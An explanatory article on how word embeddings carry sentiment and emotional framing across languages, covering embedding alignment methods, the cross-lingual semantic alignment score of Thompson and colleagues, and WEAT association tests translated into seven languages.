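# How word embeddings differ in sentiment and emotional framing across languages

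## Word embeddings and what it means for them to differ between languages

A word embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word and that a computer learns from the contexts in which the word appears. Translation systems, search tools and large language models all depend on embeddings. Embeddings reflect some of the emotion in the texts they are learned from, so words for things that writers praise tend to lie near words of praise. A word and its translation in another language can therefore lie near words with different emotional associations. This difference may reflect how speakers of the two languages feel, but it may also come from the choice of training texts or the method used to align the two languages' embeddings. Much of the difficulty in studying these differences is telling the causes apart.

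### How a word gets its numbers

In the 1950s, the linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) illustrates it with *ongchoi*, a Cantonese loanword for water spinach that few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard described in similar sentences, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

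A word can be represented by counts of the words that appear near it. To represent *cherry*, a program goes through a training corpus, the body of text from which a model learns, and counts how often each word occurs within, say, four words of *cherry*. In the Wikipedia counts that Jurafsky and Martin print, *cherry* has *pie* nearby 442 times and *computer* twice, while *information* has *pie* nearby 5 times and *computer* 3,325 times. The list of counts for each word is a vector.

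Two vectors are alike when they point in nearly the same direction, whatever their length. Take an invented corpus with only two context words, *smile* and *tears*. *Wedding* occurs 4 times near *smile* and 3 times near *tears*, so its vector is (4, 3). *Birthday* gets (12, 5) and *funeral* gets (0, 5). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(v,w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

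The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the vector's squared numbers. For *wedding* and *birthday*, the dot product is 4×12 + 3×5 = 63 and the lengths are 5 and 13, so the cosine is 63/65, or about 0.97. For *wedding* and *funeral* it is 15/25, or 0.60, and for *birthday* and *funeral* it is 25/65, or about 0.38. *Wedding* is closer to *funeral* than *birthday* is because weddings involve some tears. Dividing by length matters because frequent words have large counts with everything. If *birthday* were twice as common and its vector were (24, 10), its cosine with *wedding* would still be 0.97.

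Modern embeddings are shorter and denser than raw counts, typically with 50 to 1,000 numbers per word. Skip-gram, an algorithm in the software package word2vec, starts by assigning each word a random vector. It then goes through the corpus, moving each word's vector slightly towards those of nearby words and away from those of a few words drawn at random. In *a tablespoon of apricot jam*, for example, it moves *apricot* towards *jam* and away from a random word such as *Tolstoy*. After many steps, words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. FastText, a later program, builds each word's vector from vectors for fragments of its spelling, which helps with languages where a verb or noun has many rare forms. Its developers offer ready-made embeddings for 157 languages.

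The words with the highest cosine similarity to a given word are its nearest neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin show *honey*, *candy*, *juice* and *chocolate* near *sweet*. Neighbours depend on the model's settings as well as on the language. When a skip-gram model was trained with a context window of two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, were other fictional schools. With five words on each side, they were *Dumbledore*, *Malfoy* and *half-blood*. A comparison between two languages therefore needs the same window in both, or the window may cause the difference.

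Word2vec and fastText make static embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every context. The English word *mouse* gets one vector for both the rodent and the computer device, which mixes the emotional associations of the two. Language models such as BERT compute contextual embeddings, which give a word a new vector in each sentence. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) examined three early models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that one static vector per word could explain on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's contextual vectors, in every layer. A finding about a word's static embedding in French may therefore not hold for the same word inside a language model, and has to be tested there.

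### Why vectors from separate spaces do not compare

The simplest way to handle several languages is to train a separate set of embeddings for each, such as one space for Italian and another for English. The cosine between the vectors for Italian *matrimonio* and English *wedding* would then be meaningless, and the toy vectors show why.

Rotating the whole plane a quarter-turn anticlockwise moves *wedding* from (4, 3) to (−3, 4), *birthday* to (−5, 12) and *funeral* to (−5, 0). The angles among the three words don't change, so *wedding* and *birthday* still have a cosine of 0.97. But the cosine between the old and new vectors for *wedding* is (4×−3 + 3×4)/25 = 0, which would suggest two unrelated words even though both vectors represent the same one.

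In raw count vectors, each axis belongs to a particular context word, which fixes the orientation of the space. Learned embeddings have no fixed orientation. Skip-gram training depends only on dot products, which don't change when the whole space is rotated, so every orientation works equally well and the random starting values determine which one training produces. Even two runs on the same English text can produce differently oriented spaces. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017), in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, compare this to two cartographers who draw England without a compass and produce correct maps that are rotated copies of each other.

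Separate spaces are still useful if distances are measured only within each space. A researcher can measure whether *matrimonio* lies nearer to pleasant or unpleasant words in the Italian space, do the same for *wedding* in the English space, and then compare the results. The researcher can also list each word's neighbours in its own language and translate the lists.

### Joining the spaces with a mapping

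A second approach trains the spaces separately and afterwards looks for a transformation, a mapping, that brings one onto the other. It works because the spaces have similar shapes. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed this in 2013, even for languages as distant as English and Vietnamese, and learned a mapping from a dictionary of 5,000 word pairs. Later work restricted the mapping to an orthogonal one, meaning a rotation or a reflection with no stretching. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, write the solution as

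$$W = UV^{T}, \quad \text{where} \quad U\Sigma V^{T} = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^{T})$$

Here X is a table of vectors for the dictionary words in the source language, one word per column, and Y holds the vectors of their translations in the same order. W is the mapping: multiplying a source word's vector by W gives its position in the target language's space. The raised T means that rows and columns change places. SVD stands for singular value decomposition, a standard procedure that splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection (Vᵀ), a stretch along the axes (Σ) and another rotation or reflection (U). The formula throws away the stretch and keeps the turning. (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2017), in *A Survey of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Models*, write VUᵀ for the same mapping, because they put words in rows.)

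The orthogonal matrix W should minimize the total squared distance between the mapped source vectors and their translations. Because an orthogonal W preserves lengths, this is equivalent to maximizing the sum of the dot products between the mapped words and their translations. With the decomposition above, that sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of (UᵀWV)Σ. The matrix UᵀWV is also orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the entries of Σ are never negative. The sum is therefore largest when UᵀWV is the identity matrix, which happens when W = UVᵀ.

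In the toy case, a dictionary of two pairs matches the turned *wedding* and *birthday* with their unturned versions. From these pairs, the procedure finds a quarter-turn clockwise. This mapping moves the turned *funeral*, which was not in the dictionary, from (−5, 0) back to its original position at (0, 5).

Real languages fit less neatly. With 5,000 training pairs and 1,500 test words, Smith and colleagues found that the orthogonal mapping put the right Italian word closest to the English one 37% of the time, against 34% for Mikolov's unrestricted mapping. Refinements raised the orthogonal mapping's score to 43%. Some of the remaining errors come from hubs, words that are the nearest neighbour of many others. Conneau and colleagues corrected for hubs by doubling the cosine of two words and subtracting each word's average similarity to its closest words in the other language. They also found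 a way to learn the mapping without a dictionary. Their program adjusts W until a second program can no longer distinguish mapped source vectors from target vectors. It then takes the pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours as a dictionary and applies the formula for W to those pairs. This method reached 66.2% on an English–Italian benchmark where the best method with a dictionary reached 63.7%. It matches the two sets of vectors by shape alone, so its success is good evidence that much of their structure is common to both languages.

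For some language pairs, the embedding spaces differ too much in shape for orthogonal mapping to work well. *Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (2019) attributes these failures to the mismatch and proposes adjusting each space before the mapping. Orthogonal mapping is still used with newer embeddings, and *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applies it to word vectors from large language models to search for words that have no counterpart in another language.

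Restricting the mapping to rotations is useful for studying emotional associations. Conneau and colleagues point out that an orthogonal matrix preserves dot products and distances, so the mapping cannot change how close an Italian word is to other Italian words. It also cannot make all translations coincide. A rotation in 300 dimensions has 44,850 adjustable quantities, while 5,000 word pairs have 1.5 million coordinates to match, so most individual mismatches remain. However, the mapping is the best compromise across all the dictionary's pairs, assuming that the words in each pair have the same meaning. If speakers feel differently about the emotional words in a pair, the mapping absorbs some of that difference.

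### Training languages together

The third approach, joint training, trains one model on several languages at once, so their words share a single space from the start. Early versions used translated sentences and, as Smith and colleagues describe, penalized the model when similar words in the two languages were not close together. Ruder and colleagues argue that, for methods that learn from matched words, mapping and joint training have nearly the same objective, and that the choice of bilingual data matters more than the choice of algorithm.

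Large language models take joint training much further. One network is trained on text in many languages, often without any dictionary, and any links between the languages come from its shared parameters. XLM-RoBERTa, whose emotion words a later section examines, is one such multilingual model, as are the general-purpose models that most people now use. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey of 106 papers, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025) call multilingualism a core property of recent models. The languages seldom contribute equal amounts of text, so an emotional association that is common in English may affect how the model represents a word in a language with far less text, even if nobody programmed it to do so.

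### Emotional framing

Words that refer to the same thing can evoke different feelings. *Innocent* and *naive* overlap in meaning, but *innocent* is more favorable, and *replica* sounds more respectable than *knockoff*. Emotional framing means the evaluations and emotions that a word's associations carry.

The usual measures go back to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who found in 1957 that the feelings attached to words vary mainly along three dimensions. Valence is how positive a word feels, arousal is how exciting it feels, from calm to agitated, and dominance is how much in control it makes one feel. *Relations of social cognition with affective states* reports a set of ratings in which *anger* was low in valence, high in arousal and in the middle for dominance. Jurafsky and Martin give *heartbreak* scores of 2.5 for valence, 5.7 for arousal and 3.6 for dominance, and *courageous* scores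 of 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4. The two words are almost equally arousing but differ sharply in valence and dominance, which a single positive-or-negative score would not show.

Psychologists get such numbers by asking speakers of a language to rate how each word makes them feel, and publish the averages as affective norms. The best-known English set, by Amy Beth Warriner and colleagues, covers 13,915 words rated by 1,827 people. On its valence scale, according to *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, 1 meant feeling unhappy, annoyed or despairing and 9 meant feeling happy, pleased or hopeful. Embeddings are learned from text without these ratings, so if *heartbreak* lies near unpleasant words in an embedding space, the norms can be used to check whether that placement matches how speakers feel about the word. The raters all lived in the United States,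 so this check doesn't cover English speakers elsewhere.

### Three things that all go by the name of bias

Researchers call almost any emotional lean in an embedding a bias, and the word covers cases that call for opposite responses.

Some leanings in embeddings reflect preferences that most people share. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), covered in a later section. They used it to show that embeddings trained on English web text place flowers nearer than insects to pleasant words, as people do in reaction-time experiments. This association does not need correcting. But the same embeddings also placed African-American names nearer than European-American names to unpleasant words, which is a prejudice, so an association can be harmful even when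 it matches a human one.

Other leans reflect real cultural differences in how speakers of two languages feel about something. Accurate embeddings should show these differences. Gamboa and colleagues stress that stereotypes depend on culture, and criticise the habit of translating an American test and assuming it measures the same thing in Korea or Sweden.

The remaining sense of bias is a slant that comes from the text a model learned from. It can appear even within one language. *Awful* once meant full of awe, and embeddings trained on older English books place it near different words than embeddings trained on recent books do. The type of text also matters. In *Are We Consistently Biased?*, Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) ran one algorithm on English Wikipedia, web pages and tweets, and the preference for musical instruments over weapons was clearly weaker in the tweets. This difference came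 from the text, not from a change in English speakers' attitudes. Training can also exaggerate what the text contains. Jurafsky and Martin cite several studies in which gendered words were more gendered in the embeddings than in the underlying word statistics.

In principle, researchers can tell the three apart. A shared preference should appear in many languages and many kinds of text. If researchers change the corpus but keep the language, a slant should shift, while a cultural difference should persist and agree with what speakers report. In practice, researchers often have only one corpus per language, usually its Wikipedia, so they cannot separate culture from slant using the embeddings alone.

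### Carrying a slant and erasing a difference

A model can pick up the slant of the text it was trained on, so that a quirk of the corpus looks like a trait of the language. Suppose a model is trained on Italian recipe sites and a hospital's English diet leaflets. It will place *burro* near words like *soft* and *delicious*, and *butter* near words like *cholesterol* and *avoid*. This difference would come from the choice of texts and would not show that Italians love butter and the English fear it.

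A model can also erase a real difference. In Mandarin the word for *four* sounds nearly like the word for *death*, and many buildings in Chinese-speaking places have no fourth floor. English speakers have no such unease about the number. The two words for *four* are correct translations of each other, but if joint training pulls the Chinese word close to the English one, its vector can stop reflecting that unease. A program that suggests phone numbers or flat numbers to Chinese customers could then recommend ones containing four without any sign of a problem.

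Separate embedding spaces preserve the differences between languages, including those that come only from the text used to train them. Forcing translations closer together removes some of these accidental differences, but also some real differences in how speakers feel.

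## Comparing word neighbourhoods across 41 languages

Researchers can't directly compare vectors from separate spaces, but they can compare how words are arranged within each space. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, did this for 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They wanted evidence on an old dispute over whether words such as *dog*, *sad* and *run* label categories that all people perceive or categories that each community builds as its language develops. If everyone perceives the same categories, speakers everywhere should use the translations in much the same contexts. If each community builds its own, the translations should differ more between peoples who have less in common.

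### How the semantic alignment score works

The words came from NorthEuraLex, a dictionary-based database that lists each language's word for the same set of concepts. The vectors came from fastText, trained separately on each language's edition of Wikipedia. Thompson and colleagues illustrate the method with English *Tuesday* and Danish *tirsdag*.

The program first finds the *k* nearest neighbours of *Tuesday* in the English space, with *k* set to 100. It considers only words in the database, so that every neighbour has a translation. It then looks up the Danish translations of those neighbours and measures how similar each one is to *tirsdag* in the Danish space. This gives two lists of 100 cosine similarities, one English and one Danish, and the program computes the correlation between them. Finally it repeats the procedure from the other side, starting with the 100 nearest neighbours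 of *tirsdag*, and averages the two correlations. The result is the semantic alignment score. Karidi, Grossman and Abend (2024), in *Aligning Alignments*, write it in roughly this form:

$$a_{1\to 2} = \rho\Big(\big(\cos(v_1, n^{(1)}_i)\big)_{i=1}^{k},\ \big(\cos(v_2, n^{(2)}_i)\big)_{i=1}^{k}\Big), \qquad a = \frac{a_{1\to 2} + a_{2\to 1}}{2}$$

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors of the word and its translation, each n⁽¹⁾ is a neighbour in the first language, and each n⁽²⁾ is that neighbour's translation. The Pearson correlation, ρ, is 1 when two lists rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

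A correlation does not depend on the overall level of the numbers. Danish *torsdag* (Thursday), *mandag* (Monday) and *fredag* (Friday) are each about 0.1 less similar to *tirsdag* than their English equivalents are to *Tuesday*. This hardly affects the alignment, which is high because the days of the week come first in both languages, followed by the times of day, with the months further down.

*Beautiful* and French *beau* score much lower. Three of the closest English neighbours of *beautiful* are *colourful* (0.55), *love* (0.53) and *delicate* (0.51). Their French translations have similarities to *beau* of 0.22 (*multicolore*), 0.32 (*aimer*) and 0.20 (*fin*). On these three pairs alone, the correlation would be about 0.16. The score is low because the similarities drop unevenly in French, which changes the order of the neighbours; a uniform drop would not lower it. *Fille* is only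 0.02 less similar to *beau* than *girl* is to *beautiful*, and *triste* (sad) shows no drop at all.

The nearest neighbours of the French *beau* include *frère* (brother), *père* (father), *fils* (son) and *oncle* (uncle), and *frère* is 0.42 more similar to *beau* than *brother* is to *beautiful*. This is probably because French uses *beau* in its words for in-laws and step-relatives, such as *beau-frère* (brother-in-law) and *beau-père* (father-in-law). *Fin* means both "end" and "delicate", and a static embedding mixes the two. A good part of this low score therefore probably comes from family vocabulary and double meanings, and it shouldn't be read as a sign that French speakers feel less warmly about beauty.

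### Checking the score against people

Thompson and colleagues compared their scores with ratings of how similar in meaning translation pairs are. The correlation was 0.33 for 201 Dutch–English pairs and 0.29 for 192 Japanese–English pairs. The Japanese–English correlation barely changed (0.30) when they replaced the dictionary translations with machine translations. The Dutch–English and Japanese–English results are both well beyond chance, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the ratings. When they averaged the Dutch–English words within 15 subject areas, the correlation rose to 0.60.

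They also used a set of 750 drawings that speakers of six languages had named. Every Spanish speaker called one drawing *percha*, while 77% of English speakers called it a *hanger* and only 33% of Italians gave the most common Italian answer, *appendino*. Larger differences in agreement between languages went with lower alignment, even after they controlled for word frequency and how closely the languages are related.

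The score is therefore a weak guide to any single pair of words and a better one to groups. Karidi and colleagues reached a similar view by comparing neighbour-based scores in 16 languages with a measure built on colexification, the use of one word for several concepts. English *right*, for example, means both "correct" and "not left". The two measures disagreed about individual words but largely agreed about subject areas. Only the neighbour-based scores correlated with outside measures of similarity.

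### The English baseline

Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using two sets of embeddings trained on different corpora. The average alignment of a word with itself was 0.53, where a perfect score is 1. *Thirty* scored 0.98 and *rustle* scored 0, presumably because *rustle* is rare and its neighbours depend on the few texts that contain it.

Any score between languages has to be compared with this figure, because some of the mismatch would appear even if the language stayed the same. *Sad*, for instance, scores 0.32 across languages, which is 0.68 below a perfect score. A change of corpus alone lowers the score of an average English word by 0.47, so about two-thirds of the drop for *sad* might have nothing to do with language. *Move* scores 0.14, and the same calculation leaves a larger share of its drop unexplained.

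| Words compared | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| *Thirty*, English with English | 0.98 |
| Average word, English with English | 0.53 |
| Best-aligned number, time and kinship words, across languages | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| *Food*, across languages | 0.42 |
| *Dog*, across languages | 0.37 |
| *Sad*, across languages | 0.32 |
| *Water*, across languages | 0.28 |
| *Move*, across languages | 0.14 |
| *Feather* and *branch*, across languages | 0.12 |

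The baseline of 0.53 is rough. It averages words that vary as widely as *rustle* and *thirty*, so the baseline for *sad* alone might be well above or below it. English also has far more text than most languages, so two corpora of Latvian or Irish might agree less than two corpora of English do. On the other hand, the comparisons between languages use only encyclopedia articles, while the two English corpora may have contained different kinds of text. An ideal test would give every word in every language its own baseline.

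### Which words align

Of the 21 subject areas, quantity, time and kinship had the most similar word neighbourhoods across languages. The house, basic actions and motion had the least similar, and emotions and values ranked seventh from last. Thompson and colleagues attribute the high rankings to internal structure. Once a language counts in tens, *five* and *ten* have to relate to each other much as *cinco* and *diez* do. Close kinship terms differ along a few dimensions such as sex and generation, while *feather* doesn't belong to a comparable system.

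Number words also show how sensitive the method is to quirks of vocabulary. Hungarian *hét*, which means both "seven" and "week", aligns poorly. So do Danish numerals based on an old system of counting in twenties, such as *tres* (60), originally "three times twenty". *Tres* means exactly 60 today, so its lower score must come from how the word occurs in text. An emotion word could also score low for this reason.

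Part of speech alone explained 16% of the variation in scores, and verbs and prepositions scored near the bottom. A word also aligned less well if it was much more frequent in one language than in the other. Together with subject area and how crowded a word's neighbourhood was, these factors accounted for 30% of the variation, and none of them concerns how speakers feel.

### Culture or corpus?

The study's most ambitious claim is that words align better between languages whose speakers have similar cultures. It measured the cultural similarity of 39 societies as the share of 92 recorded non-linguistic traits, such as rules about where a married couple lives, that each pair had in common. Alignment rose with cultural similarity (a regression coefficient of 0.20) and fell with geographic distance (−0.20) and, among Indo-European languages, with distance on the family tree (−0.178). Cultural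 similarity still predicted alignment after controlling for geography and history, and the three together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment between languages.

These results may reflect what each Wikipedia edition covers rather than how speakers understand words. *Quantifying Semantic Alignment Across Languages* (2018), an earlier paper on 55 languages by the same researchers, noted that the Spanish and Portuguese editions are more alike in content than the English and Russian ones. Peoples with similar cultures probably write about similar things. Their languages could therefore have similar word vectors even if speakers of every language understood each word the same way.

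Corpus size is a problem too. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, found that the accuracy of mapping a language's embeddings onto English ones correlated at 0.72 with the size of that language's Wikipedia. Poor mappings had usually been attributed to differences between the languages themselves. When Vulić and colleagues cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of a small one, Spanish became as hard to align with English as Quechua. Basque normally trails Spanish by 0.291 on their accuracy scale of 0 to 1, but controls that included corpus size, topic and word endings shrank the gap to 0.129, so more than half of it came from the training conditions. They also point out that a bot generated most of the articles in the Swedish, Cebuano and Waray editions. They measured mapping accuracy rather than Thompson's score, but both depend on the similarities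 between words matching those between their translations.

Thompson and colleagues set minimum standards for the quality of a language's Wikipedia data, and 41 languages met them. Their cultural analysis covered 39 languages, but only 20 of these were among the 41. They repeated the analysis on those 20 and reached the same conclusions, which eases the concern that the smallest Wikipedia editions distorted the cultural result.

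Their replications help more. They recomputed the scores with embeddings trained on film and television subtitles, and again with embeddings trained on Wikipedia combined with Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. The new scores correlated strongly with the originals for individual words, subject areas and pairs of languages. Subtitles are a particularly useful check because many are translations of the same films, so the topics are similar across languages. But a subtitle translated from English may carry English phrasing into the other language and hide a real difference. Wikipedia and subtitles are likely to bias the results in different ways, so a pattern that appears in both is hard to attribute to the flaws of either.

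Societies that make their living in similar ways, for example by farming or herding, had better-aligned words for food and drink (a correlation of 0.30) and for animals (0.29). Encyclopedia size alone also gives little reason for similar livelihoods to matter most for these words.

However, overall cultural similarity did not significantly predict the alignment of emotion words, or of words for motion, basic actions and cognition. Feelings may vary little with culture, or, equally, traits to do with farming, marriage and political succession may be the wrong ones to look at. Either way, the finding that culture shapes shared meaning can't simply be extended to emotional associations.

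### The same essay questions in 35 native languages

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, held the topic nearly constant by using 38,500 essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL). The writers had 35 native languages, with an equal number of essays for each, and all answered questions from the same set of 28. Because everyone wrote in English, the analysis didn't need a dictionary. Their supplement reports that word frequencies correlated at 0.84 on average between pairs of native-language groups, so the groups wrote about much the same things.

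For all 35 native languages, essays by speakers of the same language were still more alike than essays by speakers of different languages. The difference was smaller among high-scoring essays, as one would expect if writers lose some habits of their first language as their English improves. Lewis and colleagues also found that geographic, environmental and cultural distance helped predict how much two languages differed in meaning.

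This is the best evidence that the differences aren't just a product of Wikipedia. It doesn't separate language from upbringing, since students from one country share schools and newspapers as well as a native language. But that hardly matters for whether groups of speakers really associate words differently.

*Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026) compares 196 basic concepts across 81 languages, using vectors from two jointly trained models, multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. It measures how much the similarities among concepts differ between languages, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings of similarity and 1 means no relationship. In multilingual BERT, a group that included numerals, time, colour and evaluation scored 0.874, while nature and motion scored 0.924. In XLM-RoBERTa, the scores were 0.922 and 0.977. The order agrees with Thompson's, but the values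 are all close to 1, so the models' vectors for these words share little structure across languages. This may be partly because Wang and colleagues fed in each word alone, while models of this kind are trained on running text.

In both models, languages that are geographically further apart differed more in the group of words that included time and evaluation, and less closely related languages differed more in every group. The second finding may partly reflect similar spelling among related languages, because relatedness was estimated from the forms of core vocabulary and the models build their vectors from pieces of spelling.

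### Do abstract words vary more?

If all people share the same senses, words for things they can see and touch should align best across languages. Thompson and colleagues found no such pattern (p = 0.33), but Lewis and colleagues found a strong one. They sorted words into ten bands by how concrete English speakers rate them, measured the distances between all the words in each band, and correlated those distances across 595 pairs of languages. Languages agreed more in the more concrete bands, and the correlation between concreteness and agreement was 0.82 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the essays. These correlations are so high partly because each is calculated from ten band averages, which smooth out the variation between individual words.

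Lewis and colleagues tested whether concrete words simply have more consistent contexts in any text by reshuffling the essays into 35 collections of the same size, each mixing all the native languages. The effect of concreteness vanished (r = 0.02), so it seems to depend on differences between the languages.

Lewis and colleagues attribute their conflict with Thompson to differences in which words were sampled and how they were compared. Their Wikipedia analysis drew 10,000 words evenly from the whole range of concreteness, while Thompson's list covers 21 chosen subject areas and leans heavily towards concrete words. Thompson's score also uses only a word's 100 nearest neighbours, whereas theirs includes distant words too. An unsigned and undated analysis notebook, *concreteness analyses*, suggests that the choice of words matters more. On Thompson's list, neither Thompson's score nor an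 alternative based on correlated word distances was related to concreteness. The notebook is weak evidence by itself, but the explanation is plausible. The abstract words on Thompson's list include numbers, kinship terms and units of time, which align unusually well because they form tight systems. A random sample of abstract words contains far more words like *injustice* and *democracy*, which don't belong to such systems.

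The two results are compatible. Abstract words seem to vary more across a whole vocabulary, while Thompson's null result holds for a short list of basic words. Most words for emotions and values are fairly abstract, so there is reason to expect larger differences among them than *sad* alone would suggest.

Lewis and colleagues also found that languages agree more about relations within a cluster of related words than between clusters. Foods are near other foods in almost every language, but the distance from food to, say, religion varies. This matters because emotional framing often links a topic to a feeling in a different cluster. A score based on nearest neighbours can miss such a link.

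### Why the score has no direction

The alignment score falls when a word and its translation have different neighbours, for example if *wedding* lies near *joy* in one language and its translation lies near *tears* in another. Swapping the two languages would give the same score, because the last step averages both directions. The score therefore does not show which language has the happier word, or even whether the words differ in happiness. Thompson and colleagues do mention a difference in feeling, between English *impressed* and the more negative Italian *impressionato*, but they take it from human ratings.

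A high score doesn't guarantee shared feeling either. Number words align better than almost anything else, but the score probably wouldn't reflect the Mandarin link between *four* and *death*. The neighbours of *four* are mostly other numbers, which relate to it in much the same way wherever people count in tens. One extra association among 100 neighbours would barely lower the correlation. To find out which of two translations is more positive, a researcher has to compare each with words whose valence is already known.

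## Association tests for pleasant and unpleasant words in many languages

Psychologists measure unspoken preferences with a sorting task called the Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Participants sort words as quickly as possible using two keys. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share a key, and insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers share a key with unpleasant words, and insects with pleasant ones. People are slower in the second round because these pairings run against what they expect. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), by Caliskan and colleagues, replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. Each cosine compares two words in the same embedding space, so researchers can run the test on separately trained embeddings in many languages and compare the results.

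### How the test works

WEAT needs four lists of words. Two contain target words, the things under study, such as flowers and insects. The other two contain attribute words: pleasant ones such as *love*, *sunrise* and *diploma*, and unpleasant ones such as *filth*, *grief* and *jail*. For each target word *t*, a program calculates how much more similar it is, on average, to the pleasant words (A) than to the unpleasant words (B):

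$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\cos(t,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B}\cos(t,b)$$

The test statistic adds up these scores for the flowers (X) and subtracts the total for the insects (Y):

$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

The effect size, *d*, is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of all the scores together:

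$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)}{\mathrm{sd}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

For a toy case, take *love* as the only pleasant word, with the vector (1, 0), and *filth* as the only unpleasant one, with (0, 1). Two flowers and two insects get these invented vectors:

| Word | Vector | Cosine with *love* | Cosine with *filth* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *rose* | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
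| *poppy* | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| *bee* | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| *wasp* | (5, 12) | 0.38 | 0.92 | −0.54 |

The poppy scores below the bee, which could happen in a corpus that often mentions opium and honey. The test statistic is (0.68 − 0.20) − (0.20 − 0.54) = 0.82. The flowers average 0.24 and the insects −0.17. Dividing the difference between these averages by the standard deviation of the four scores, about 0.45, gives an effect size *d* of about 0.9. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

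A permutation test checks whether chance could produce such a result. The program splits the four words into two pairs in all six possible ways, regardless of which are flowers, and recalculates the statistic each time. Two of the six splits, the real one and the one that puts *rose* with *bee*, give at least 0.82. The p-value is therefore about 0.33, so the toy result is not significant despite its large effect size. Real lists have 25 words each, which allows about 126 trillion splits, so programs usually try a random sample of them.

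Swapping the scores of the poppy and the bee would put both flowers above both insects and raise *d* to about 1.8. With lists of equal length, *d* can't go above 2, because the gap between the groups also adds to the spread in the denominator. A published value of 1.67 is therefore close to the maximum.

The effect size, *d*, measures how cleanly the scores separate flowers from insects. Doubling every score leaves *d* unchanged. So does adding 0.6 to every score, even though *wasp* would then be closer to *love* than to *filth*. Bryson (2017), a co-author of WEAT, similarly notes that the human test compares one pair of groupings with the opposite pair, so half of it can't be used on its own to show that people like flowers or dislike insects. A higher *d* in Spanish than in German therefore doesn't show that Spanish words for flowers are more positive.

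### The same lists in seven languages

The English lists come from studies of American students. In 1969, students in Maryland and Illinois had 30 seconds to write down as many flowers, insects, instruments or weapons as they could. In 1986, students in Ohio rated words for pleasantness. From these studies, Greenwald's team chose 25 words for each list that students would know and that had only one meaning.

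Lauscher and Glavaš translated the lists into German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Croatian and Turkish and called the collection XWEAT. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. Where a language marks gender, as German does with *Freund* and *Freundin* for *friend*, they included both forms. They dropped the tests that depend on African-American and European-American names, most of which don't occur in the vocabularies of the other languages. Two of the six remaining tests use pleasant and unpleasant words. The effect sizes below come from fastText vectors trained on each language's Wikipedia.

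| Language | Flowers against insects | Instruments against weapons |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.67 | 1.55 |
| Spanish | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| Croatian | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| German | 1.36 | 1.25 |
| Italian | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Russian | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| Turkish | 1.21 | 0.83 |

All fourteen results are significant. Word lists that American students produced decades ago still separate flowers from insects by pleasantness in Turkish, which is good evidence that the preference for flowers is widely shared. Results varied far more on the tests of gender stereotypes. On the test of whether science words are closer to male words and arts words to female ones, German scored 0.05 and Turkish 1.72.

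The scores in the table, highest for English and lowest for Turkish, may not reflect how strongly speakers feel. Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that a smaller corpus offers fewer contexts in which a preference can show up, and the Turkish and Croatian Wikipedias were the smallest of the seven. German had the second-largest Wikipedia and still scored low across the six tests, from which they infer that German texts really are less biased. Size alone can't explain the scores, because Croatian scored higher on flowers and insects than German, Italian and Russian, which all have larger Wikipedias.

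Their experiments on English alone give a better reason to distrust the ranking. They trained several algorithms on English Wikipedia and ran the same test on each. For flowers and insects, FastText scored 1.67. GloVe, which learns from a table of how often words occur together, scored 1.41, and Dict2vec, which adds dictionary definitions, scored 1.35. CBOW, a relative of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours, scored 1.20. Scores therefore vary about as much between algorithms in English (0.47) as between the seven languages with one algorithm (0.46). For instruments and weapons, the gap between algorithms (0.28) is smaller than between languages (0.72), so the low Turkish score there is harder to dismiss.

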